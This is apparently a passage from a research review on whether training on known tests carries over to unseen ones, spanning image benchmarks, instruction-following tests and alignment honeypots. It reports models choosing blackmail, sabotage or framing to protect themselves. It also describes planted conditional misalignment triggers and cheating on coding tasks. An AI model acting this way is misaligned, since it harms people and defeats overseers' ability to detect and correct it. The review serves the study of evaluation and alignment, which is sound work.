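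The three noises in ImageNet-C overlapped heavily with one another, and the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped substantially. A network can therefore get much of its ImageNet-C score from a single skill. Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that overlapped with none of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One paints the edge of the picture a single shade, and the other covers a random square. Three of four training methods known for good ImageNet-C scores did worse on both corruptions than ordinary training did. DeepAugment raised the error score from 53 to 60 on the first and from 63 to 72 on the second, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100.

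Treating transformations as data points also explains why removing the exact test corruption from training isn't enough. Researchers who used ImageNet-C customarily removed it, but near-duplicates remained. For example, Patch Gaussian resembles the glass blur corruption, which shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and so acts more like noise than blur. The original rules also let researchers train on uniform noise and test on Gaussian noise.

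Mintun and colleagues recommend treating similar transformations with the same care as identical ones, and keeping separate validation and test sets of dissimilar transformations. By that standard, the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied are a poor check, because they resemble the original 15. Likewise, a language model developer who promised never to train on an auditor's typo generator could train on text with scanning errors instead and gain much of the same advantage.

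### Perturbations that the developer did not foresee

The corruptions discussed so far are random. Researchers have also studied attacks, in which a program searches for an alteration that makes a network fail. The usual defence is to train on such attacks, and the question is again whether this training protects the network against attacks the defender did not anticipate.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against one attack at a time and tested them against others. L∞, the most common attack in this research, can change every pixel, but only up to a fixed limit. A network's score is its accuracy under an attack, scaled so that 100 is the best accuracy networks reached by training against that attack.

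| Training | Score against L∞ | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit of 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit of 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit of 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped against every kind of attack on average. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on the L∞ attack used in training but reduced robustness to the others. A developer who watched only the L∞ score would have kept training past the point where it was useful.

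In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) introduced 18 new attacks and chose eight attacks, which defenders may not train on, as a core test. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1.6% of pictures correctly under these eight attacks, and training against L∞ raised this to 10.0%. The best model, DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, reached 27.7%. DINOv2 is also a much larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of broad training. A more controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 combined L∞ training with a broad augmentation method, and accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%.

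Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out when robustness should carry over. Let S(*x*) be the set of altered versions of an input *x* that training covers, and T(*x*) a larger set that contains all of S(*x*) and more. L_S and L_T are the network's average losses on the worst version in each set. The network first extracts features *h* from the input and then classifies them. The *variation* of the features is:

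V(*h*, T) = E_x[max ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖], where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both in T(*x*)

It measures how far apart the features of two versions of one input can be. Suppose that a change of one unit in the features changes the classifier's output by at most σ, and that a change of one unit in the output changes the loss by at most ρ. Then:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρσV(*h*, T)

A network whose features barely change under the unforeseen alterations can lose only a little performance to them. The developer can't calculate that change, V(*h*, T), because it doesn't know T. It can calculate V(*h*, S), but this helps only if V(*h*, T) ≤ *s*(V(*h*, S)) is guaranteed for some function *s*, which Dai and colleagues call an expansion function.

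Such a function may not exist. For example, if training covers only the unaltered input, V(*h*, S) is zero for every network, while V(*h*, T) could be large. Even where a function exists, the guarantee it gives may be weak. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of a network for each type of training. When the unforeseen attack was a stronger form of the one used in training, variation grew by a factor of at most 1.72. The factor reached 16.12 when networks were trained against an attack that limits the total change to a picture and the test added an L∞ attack.

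In one experiment, penalising variation during training raised accuracy against a combination of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%. Dai and colleagues caution that their bound can be loose and may predict losses poorly.

### When training covers the whole web

Huge collections of web images include many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that a high ImageNet-C score therefore no longer shows whether a network trained on such a collection is robust to new kinds of damage or was already trained on the corruptions in the test. They designed six highly artificial distortions to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

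The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of these distortions, which the models had probably never seen. This is the strongest evidence here that poor generalisation is not a fixed property of neural networks. Sufficiently broad training can prepare a model for alterations it was not specifically trained on.

Training on the test's distortions still improved accuracy substantially. Li and colleagues trained one large model on the six distortions in LAION-C, using different photographs from those in the test, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The researchers did this to show that the task was solvable, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C.

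### What carries over to text

The argument about sample size also applies to language models, since it does not depend on anything specific to images. The problem of near-duplicates applies too. An auditor of language models can also copy the design of ImageNet-C̄ by choosing dissimilar families of transformations, matching their difficulty and testing comparison models.

The distance measure is harder to transfer to text, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how far apart two text transformations are. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers, could provide a distance, but many embedding models place sentences with the same meaning close together. The distance for a paraphrase would therefore tend to be almost zero, even when the paraphrase turns a compliant response into a violation. A measure based on spelling would put typos far from the original, even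 if the model under test handles them easily. The choice of measure could therefore determine which families of transformations count as dissimilar. Before relying on a measure, an auditor would need evidence that it predicts compliance, as minimal sample distance predicted error for most image corruptions.

The overlap score of Laugros and colleagues avoids this problem, because it requires only test results. Suppose an auditor trains one copy of a small open model on requests with typos and another on requests inside forwarded emails. With invented numbers, let each entry be the compliance rate on altered requests divided by the rate on unaltered ones:

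| Training | Typos | Forwarded emails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither family | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typos | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Forwarded emails | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The overlap is ½ [(0.65 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) + (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70)], or about 0.18. On average, training on one family helps with the other less than a fifth as much as training on that other family directly, so forwarded emails would be a reasonable held-out family for a developer who knows about typos. An outsider can't retrain a company's private model and would have to assume that overlaps in a small model also hold in a large one. Laugros and colleagues found similar overlaps in two image networks, which slightly supports that assumption.

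Auditors of language models also lack a baseline model trained only on clean data. Mintun and colleagues could train a network on undamaged photographs and use it to match the difficulty of their two sets, but the web text used to train language models already contains many typos, slang messages and forwarded emails. An unlisted family may therefore be common in the training data, and the gap between listed and unlisted families may be smaller than the image results suggest. Measuring that gap requires training language models on some instructions and wordings and testing them on others.

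## Models trained on known instructions and paraphrases, then tested on new ones

IFEval is a public test that covers 25 types of instruction. Each prompt contains a task and up to three instructions about the form of the answer, such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear. NVIDIA used IFEval's templates to make training data for Nemotron-4. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

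Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether such scores would hold for new instructions. It has 58 instruction types that are not in IFEval. For example, a response may have to contain two statements for every question, or a French word at regular intervals. The researchers collected some types from chatbot users and wrote the rest themselves. They added these instructions to 300 real user requests that had never been released publicly. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

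The comparison has the same design as an audit with held-out transformation families, since developers knew IFEval's 25 instruction types but not the 58 new ones. An instruction type differs from a transformation family, though, because adding an instruction, unlike paraphrasing, changes what the model should do.

### Training on 29 other instruction types

Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several small open models on IFEval's instruction types and on IFTrain, a set of 29 new types. None of the 29 appears in either test.

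Their introduction reports that TÜLU-3-8B improved from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The detailed results show that these figures mix three models. The two starting scores belong to the finished TÜLU-3-8B, but training began from an earlier version, TÜLU-3-8B-DPO, which reached 92.2 and 44.6. The 45.9 matches the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The before-and-after scores for each model are:

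| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU-3-8B-DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

All three models improved substantially on instruction types they had not trained on. However, the researchers designed IFTrain to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. IFBench has categories with the same names, so the new types were not a random sample of what users might ask for. The gains were also uneven. TÜLU-3-8B-DPO rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on IFBench's instructions about words, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on those about counting.

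Several variations on the experiment show what helped:

- **Number ranges.** Many instruction types contain a number. In one run, training prompts set a limit of 20 to 40 sentences and test prompts a limit of 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges like these consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own ranges. Training on wider ranges worked about as well as training on the test's ranges, and often better, but the wider ranges included the test's, so this doesn't show that variety helps outside them.
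- **Instructions per request.** IFBench prompts contain at most two instructions, but training with five or six per request gave better results than training with up to three.
- **Conversation layout.** In some prompts, the instruction arrives in a later message that asks the model to rewrite its first answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on single-message IFBench prompts after training on single messages, 34.7 after training on the longer layout and 54.8 after training on a mixture.
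- **Reasoning.** A model trained from the untuned Llama 3.1, using a format that encouraged it to reason before answering, scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. TÜLU-3-8B-DPO, which is built on the same Llama model, did better on the known types and worse on the new ones.

The researchers also left out one category of IFEval instructions at a time from training. Omitting length or keyword instructions lowered the IFEval score most, while omitting those about capital letters or format barely changed it. The format result is weak evidence that skill carries over from other categories, because TÜLU-3-8B-DPO already scored 94.2 on format before this training, against 68.6 on length, and so had little room to improve.

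### Overfitting or harder instructions

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to overfitting. But the new instructions may just be harder, and the researchers acknowledge that they tried to include challenging ones. They had no comparison model that was known not to have trained on IFEval's instruction types.

Three NVIDIA models show the same gap. Before reinforcement learning, they scored 66% to 71% on IFEval and 21% to 24% on IFBench (*Nemotron-Cascade*, 2025). But their earlier training included instruction-following data from TÜLU 3, a project that had generated data for this skill, so they are not a clean baseline either.

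Training on mathematics gives a better comparison, because it targets neither test. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, rewarded two models only for correct answers to maths problems. Average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points for one and 7.9 for the other, and on IFBench by 3.2 and 1.6. A larger rise on IFEval is therefore not proof that a developer trained on its instruction types. It may just be the easier test to improve on. (These are single training runs, and the same training reduced the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.)

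An experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues supports the overfitting explanation. They trained copies of TÜLU-3-8B-DPO on the same prompts, using either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval, the known test (89.7 against 79.7), but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, the new one (30.6 against 29.3). The main training run raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so the test was not too hard to improve on.

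Adding IFEval types to the training data had a similarly narrow effect. When the data already included all 29 IFTrain types, adding 5 to 25 IFEval types made little difference to IFBench scores, although the full combination gave the best IFEval score.

Both explanations are probably partly right. IFEval scores overstated how well models would follow new instructions, but the gap of roughly 50 points does not measure overfitting alone, because nobody knows how much of it comes from difficulty.

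### IFBench in 2026

Scores on IFBench have since risen to about the level that IFEval scores had reached when IFBench appeared. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.1% for an NVIDIA model after reinforcement learning on instructions that programs can check.

Developers now train on material published with IFBench. NVIDIA trained its first Nemotron-Cascade models on IFEval's instruction types and then on IFTrain's. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain for training, and it does not contain IFBench's 58 test types. The programs that check those types are also public, so developers could train on the test types too.

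A newer experiment suggests that gains from IFTrain may not extend much beyond IFBench. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and another on their own set, LIFT-Train, which has a matching test, LIFT-Bench. In LIFT-Train, the model writes a document on a given topic and is rewarded for the required content as well as the form. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside tests that check responses against more varied, human-written requirements.

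| Test | Before training (%) | After IFTrain (%) | After LIFT-Train (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set helped most with the test built to resemble it, and neither helped much on the two outside tests, where the changes are small enough to be noise. Training on IFTrain also made the responses worse. Their median length on a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and some consisted only of the required words. IFBench could not detect this because its programs check whether a response follows the instruction, not whether it does the task.

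Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen the same damage when their model scored lower on AlpacaEval after training. When GPT-4.1 judged how well responses answered the underlying request, ignoring the added instruction, it also preferred the model from before training. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so an auditor who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

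IFBench still seems to measure real instruction-following ability. *ComplexIF* (2026), a harder test with longer conversations, ran seven open models on both benchmarks. Each model's ComplexIF score was 46% to 67% of its IFBench score, but the two tests ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 depending on how IFBench was scored. If some models had overfitted to IFBench much more than others, the rankings should have differed more. This comparison can't detect equal overfitting by all seven, because that would leave the rankings unchanged.

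### Robot instructions in new words

Language models are trained on requests in so many wordings that it is hard to study the effect of adding new ones. Some robot-control models have been trained on far fewer. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA's developers had trained each version of the model on ten instructions, one per task, and tested it on the same ten. A typical instruction is to pick up the black bowl on the stove and place it on the plate.

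Li and colleagues trained the model further on the same demonstrations, replacing the ten instructions with 210 rewordings. These were paraphrases from a language model, word substitutions and restructured sentences. They held out two sets of phrasings, one in a different register with polite openings and filler words, and one with typos and irregular capitals. They also gave a control copy the same extra training with only the original instructions. The table shows how often each copy completed its task in 250 trials.

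| Model | Original instructions (%) | Paraphrases used in training (%) | Held-out register (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Trained on rewordings | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The model trained on rewordings scored 32.8 points above the control on the paraphrases used in training and 27.2 points above it on the held-out register, so about 83% of the benefit carried over. The trained model scored 83.6% on both sets, but the held-out phrasings were easier to begin with. The original model scored ten points higher on them than on the other paraphrases, and the comparison with the control allows for that difference.

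For typos, Li and colleagues compared each model's success with its success on the original instructions. Typos and odd capitals lowered the original model's success by 28.8 points and the trained model's by 6.8. This comparison does not use the control, so a little of the improvement may come from the extra training. Some of the typo instructions were also reworded, which made them less new to the trained model. The trained model's 6.8-point drop was its largest for any type of rewording, though it was not statistically significant after correction for testing five types.

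The researchers checked whether the model had stopped using its instructions by giving it the instruction for a different task and counting how often it completed the original one anyway. It did so in 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.4% before the extra training, so it was still using its instructions.

The benefit carried over to new paraphrases less well in a second model, OpenVLA-OFT, which handled paraphrases better from the start. On the one group of tasks where rewording hurt it, the training added 9.6 points on familiar paraphrases and 4.8 on held-out ones. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

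These results probably overstate the benefit of training on paraphrases. A model trained on only ten sentences can improve a lot with almost any added variety, much more than a chatbot can. Language models from one company also wrote and checked all the rewordings, so the training and held-out sets may share a style. One of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 rewordings changed the task, but excluding them did not materially affect the results.

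### Held-out prompt templates

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, tested whether training a language model on some prompt templates (different wordings of the same question) carries over to new ones. Their method uses no answer key. The model answers each question under every training template and is trained to give the majority answer under all of them. A second part of the loss pulls uncertain or minority predictions towards the most confident majority predictions. If no answer has a majority, training skips the question.

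They measured agreement for question *i* as the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer:

P_i = Σ_c n_{i,c}(n_{i,c} − 1) / (V(V − 1))

Here V is the number of templates and n_{i,c} is the number that give answer *c*. If eight of ten templates give "yes" and two give "no", agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64.

Average agreement across 11 datasets rose by 11.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when training and testing used the same templates. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9 points. The researchers also held out five templates on each of four datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Training on five other templates improved accuracy and agreement on the held-out ones. Training on ten helped more on two of the three datasets that had enough templates.

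On the third dataset, training on ten templates gave slightly worse results than training on five, and performance recovered with 15. That dataset has only 15 templates, so the last run must have included the five test templates and is not evidence of carry-over to new ones. All the templates were ordinary rewordings, without typos or deliberate attempts to confuse the model.

Hejabi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the test instructions differed more from the training instructions. Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to represent paraphrased instructions similarly, then tested it on typos, word substitutions, random added text and paraphrases in other languages. Accuracy was modestly higher than after ordinary further training, by 2.5% on average.

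### Robustness as a result of doing the task well

A model that is good enough at a task may not need training on altered requests. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 variations. These included paraphrases, random added text, different worked examples in the prompt and different settings for the randomness of the output. They called a model robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times, right or wrong.

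Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness, partly because a model that is always right is also always consistent. If a model is right 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right under all 24 variations on only about 38% of questions (0.96²⁴). But on a dataset of film reviews where the models scored 95% to 97%, they answered consistently on 81% to 94% of questions, because their errors were concentrated on a few difficult ones.

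No type of variation stood out as especially harmful, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that the different types act as interchangeable noise. If so, a model that handled the listed types would probably handle unlisted ones too. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

Auditors should be cautious about following that advice. The study covered mild changes to tasks with known answers, not behaviour rules or adversarial requests. The link between robustness and performance was also imperfect. On one reading-comprehension dataset, two models in the same family were one point apart in performance, but one was robust on 78% of questions and the other on 56%.

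A model trained on a test's exact wording can do much worse when the instructions are paraphrased. OpenVLA completed 85.6% of its tasks with the original instructions but only 47.6% with paraphrases. Word substitutions lowered its completion rate by 14.8 points, while restructured sentences lowered it by 48.0 points.

### Conditions that favoured carry-over

Training on more varied templates, conversation layouts or paraphrase styles helped in most of these experiments. It helped most when the new material required a skill the model had already practiced in training. For example, a robot that had learned to pick out the bowl and its location from a restructured sentence could also do so when the instruction began politely. Practice at counting and formatting helped models follow new instructions about words and sentences, but helped little with the broader requirements in AdvancedIF.

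What the reward measures also seems to matter. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained NVIDIA's model on single requests with checklists written by experts. A language model graded the responses, rather than the kind of program that IFBench uses. The score on IFBench still rose from 72.3% to 76.8%, and the score on AdvancedIF rose from 50.6% to 58.3%. On MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, the score rose from 58.3% to 66.6%. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training data. Their model is also much larger than the one Goldstein and colleagues trained on IFTrain, so the better result may not be due to the reward alone.

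Even with this broader training, the gains depended in some cases on a familiar setting. Mehta and Chen trained another copy of the model on programming tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its score rose 6.3 points when it used one of the software setups from training. On the same tasks with a different setup, it rose 1.6 points, which could be chance. An auditor can therefore learn something by changing the setting in which a request arrives, even if the wording and the rule stay the same.

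## Models trained on scenarios that resemble their alignment tests

A developer can prepare a model for a test by training it on the kind of situation the test presents, without copying the test's wording. Anthropic did this with one of its own published tests, then checked whether the model also improved on audits that used other situations.

### The agentic misalignment test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models, each in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails indicating that it was about to be replaced, or that the company's plans conflicted with a goal in its instructions. The emails also gave it a way to protect itself or its goal by causing harm, such as blackmailing an executive, and implied that harmless alternatives would fail.

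Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one version of the scenario. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic later added scenarios in which the model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they offer a tempting chance to misbehave.

The rule being tested is that an AI agent shouldn't harm people to protect itself or its goals, whatever the company, job or type of harm. Anthropic released the code for the test scenarios, so any developer can study them and train on similar ones.

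### Training on similar scenarios

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to remove this behaviour. They concluded that it arose mainly because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats and so had not taught the model how to behave as an agent with tools.

Researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test. They kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

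Next, they improved the responses by giving the model an extra instruction when it generated them, for example to think carefully about its role and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of conversations, but in the new set it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and enlarging the set reduced it to about 1%.

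The researchers also tried conversations quite different from the test, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a user in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains why people at the company should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

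| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour only | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons | about 29 | about 3 |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons, larger set | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice conversations | 3 | about 1 |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

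This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity to the test, because Claude also rewrote each advice response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of a model spec. Without the rewriting, training on the advice conversations left misbehaviour at 19%, barely below the starting rate. The advice data wasn't independent of the test either, because the process for generating it started from a description of the behaviour that worried the researchers, namely a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests.

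### Held-out audits

Kutasov and colleagues also tested these models with an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which another model probes the model being tested in a wide range of situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this assessment. The model trained on advice conversations had the best overall score.

Every model was given the same audits, and the advice-trained model did better on them, so the audits' difficulty can't explain why the test-like training failed to help. The larger test-like set included ethical reasons, so adding reasons was not enough to make that training carry over to the audits.

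Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because such interventions "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Before the training, the failure rate on the honeypots was 22%, which indicated a wider problem. The training brought that rate close to zero, but the wider problem remained.

They consider training on test-like data sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to it here because the honeypots are meant to represent a much broader failure. Anthropic's later practice of drawing training data from a source separate from its audits follows the same reasoning.

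Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on the test-like scenarios. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports only two deceptive actions in about 52,000 runs of the honeypot tests. Sonnet 4.5 also did much better than its predecessors in related automated audits, probably because of other changes to its training. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence of the effect of this training.

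### Failures that standard questions miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a serious fault can survive training that improves a model's test score. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code, which makes these models misbehave on many unrelated topics, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. Afterward, the models gave acceptable answers to standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, but misbehaved again when asked to format their answers as Python code.

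Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions in the code format.

In another experiment, the training data contained poisonous recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for other dishes. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip. Typos and paraphrases would probably not have exposed this fault, because they would not have introduced the subject of fish.

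Dubiński and colleagues planted these faults on purpose, so their experiments don't show how common such faults are in released models. But Kutasov and colleagues found a related weakness in Claude Sonnet 4. In variants of the research-sabotage scenario, the model misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. An auditor can easily change the name, and the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable.

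### Teaching a model about its spec

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried teaching models the reasons for a rule before showing them examples. They trained the models on generated documents that discussed a model spec. They did this during midtraining, the stage between initial training on web text and final tuning on example conversations.

To illustrate the method, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about different specs. One spec attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The models had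 learned different rules from the same examples, and a test limited to cheese would not have revealed the difference.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec that discussed self-preservation and the idea that ends justify means, trained models on documents about the spec, and fine-tuned them on short conversations without tools. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

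The conversations looked nothing like the test, but the spec directly addressed the temptations in the test. The advantage may also shrink with more training. With 80,000 conversations, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included written reasoning.

The paper also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added reasons, and the third added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons were better at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

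Kutasov and colleagues had similar success training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

### Effects that fade with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found much less benefit from training on documents. The researchers made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that chose harmful actions, and the third on neither. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an earlier study of how writing about AI affects models' behaviour. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

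| Test, from most to least similar to the documents | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on the scenarios used to write the documents | Copy trained on good behaviour scored highest, copy trained on harmful behaviour lowest |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Chat tests, including compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | Both document-trained copies scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the third copy |
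| Agent tests, including impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

An auditor who used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents had lastingly changed the model's behaviour. Oddly, even documents about harmful AIs improved some of the chat scores. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have drawn the model's attention to alignment.

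### Rewarding beneficial traits

Another OpenAI experiment had wider effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

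On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406, a difference of 20 percentage points. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. It did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

To see how far the effect could spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model only on health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

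The reward was essential to the improvement, since training on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness did not significantly improve the model on any of ten representative evaluations. The model trained with the original reward refused more often on the alignment evaluations than the comparison model did (23.9% versus 13.2%). But when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

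Even so, good behaviour on one alignment test may not reliably predict good behaviour on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.11 between alignment evaluations across a range of OpenAI models. A developer could therefore improve greatly on one published test with little change on the rest.

### Why the results differ

All four experiments suggest that good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but that an improvement near the training data is a poor guide to how far it extends. The results conflict mainly on documents, which worked well in the two Anthropic studies and poorly in OpenAI's.

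Later training could explain much of this. Li and colleagues followed the documents with conversations that demonstrated the spec, and either one alone had much less effect than both together. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its model had no examples that connected the documents to its own behaviour.

The documents also differed in content, as OpenAI's described fictional AIs choosing between a good and a bad action, while those in the Anthropic studies discussed a particular model's spec and the reasons behind it. But content may not be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour with general stories about well-behaved AIs.

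The studies also measured different things. On a version of the blackmail scenario, OpenAI's copy trained on good behaviour did better than the copy trained on harmful behaviour, but OpenAI's agent tests looked for other faults, such as secretly breaking rules and cheating on coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports their caution, finding that about 56,000 documents presenting such cheating as compatible with good behaviour failed to prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat.

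The starting models also differed, which makes the results harder to compare with OpenAI's. In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that the agentic tests used models that had already learned to follow instructions, although the method normally comes before that stage. OpenAI used a model at an earlier stage of training.

Training on conversations has produced more consistent results than training on documents. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on both, and its paper *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the conversations instilled the intended traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations. Developers ran most of these experiments on their own models, often with internal tests, so outsiders can't repeat many of them.

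### Whether the model recognised the test

A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, and behave differently in ordinary use. This concern applies especially to honeypots because their scenarios are so contrived.

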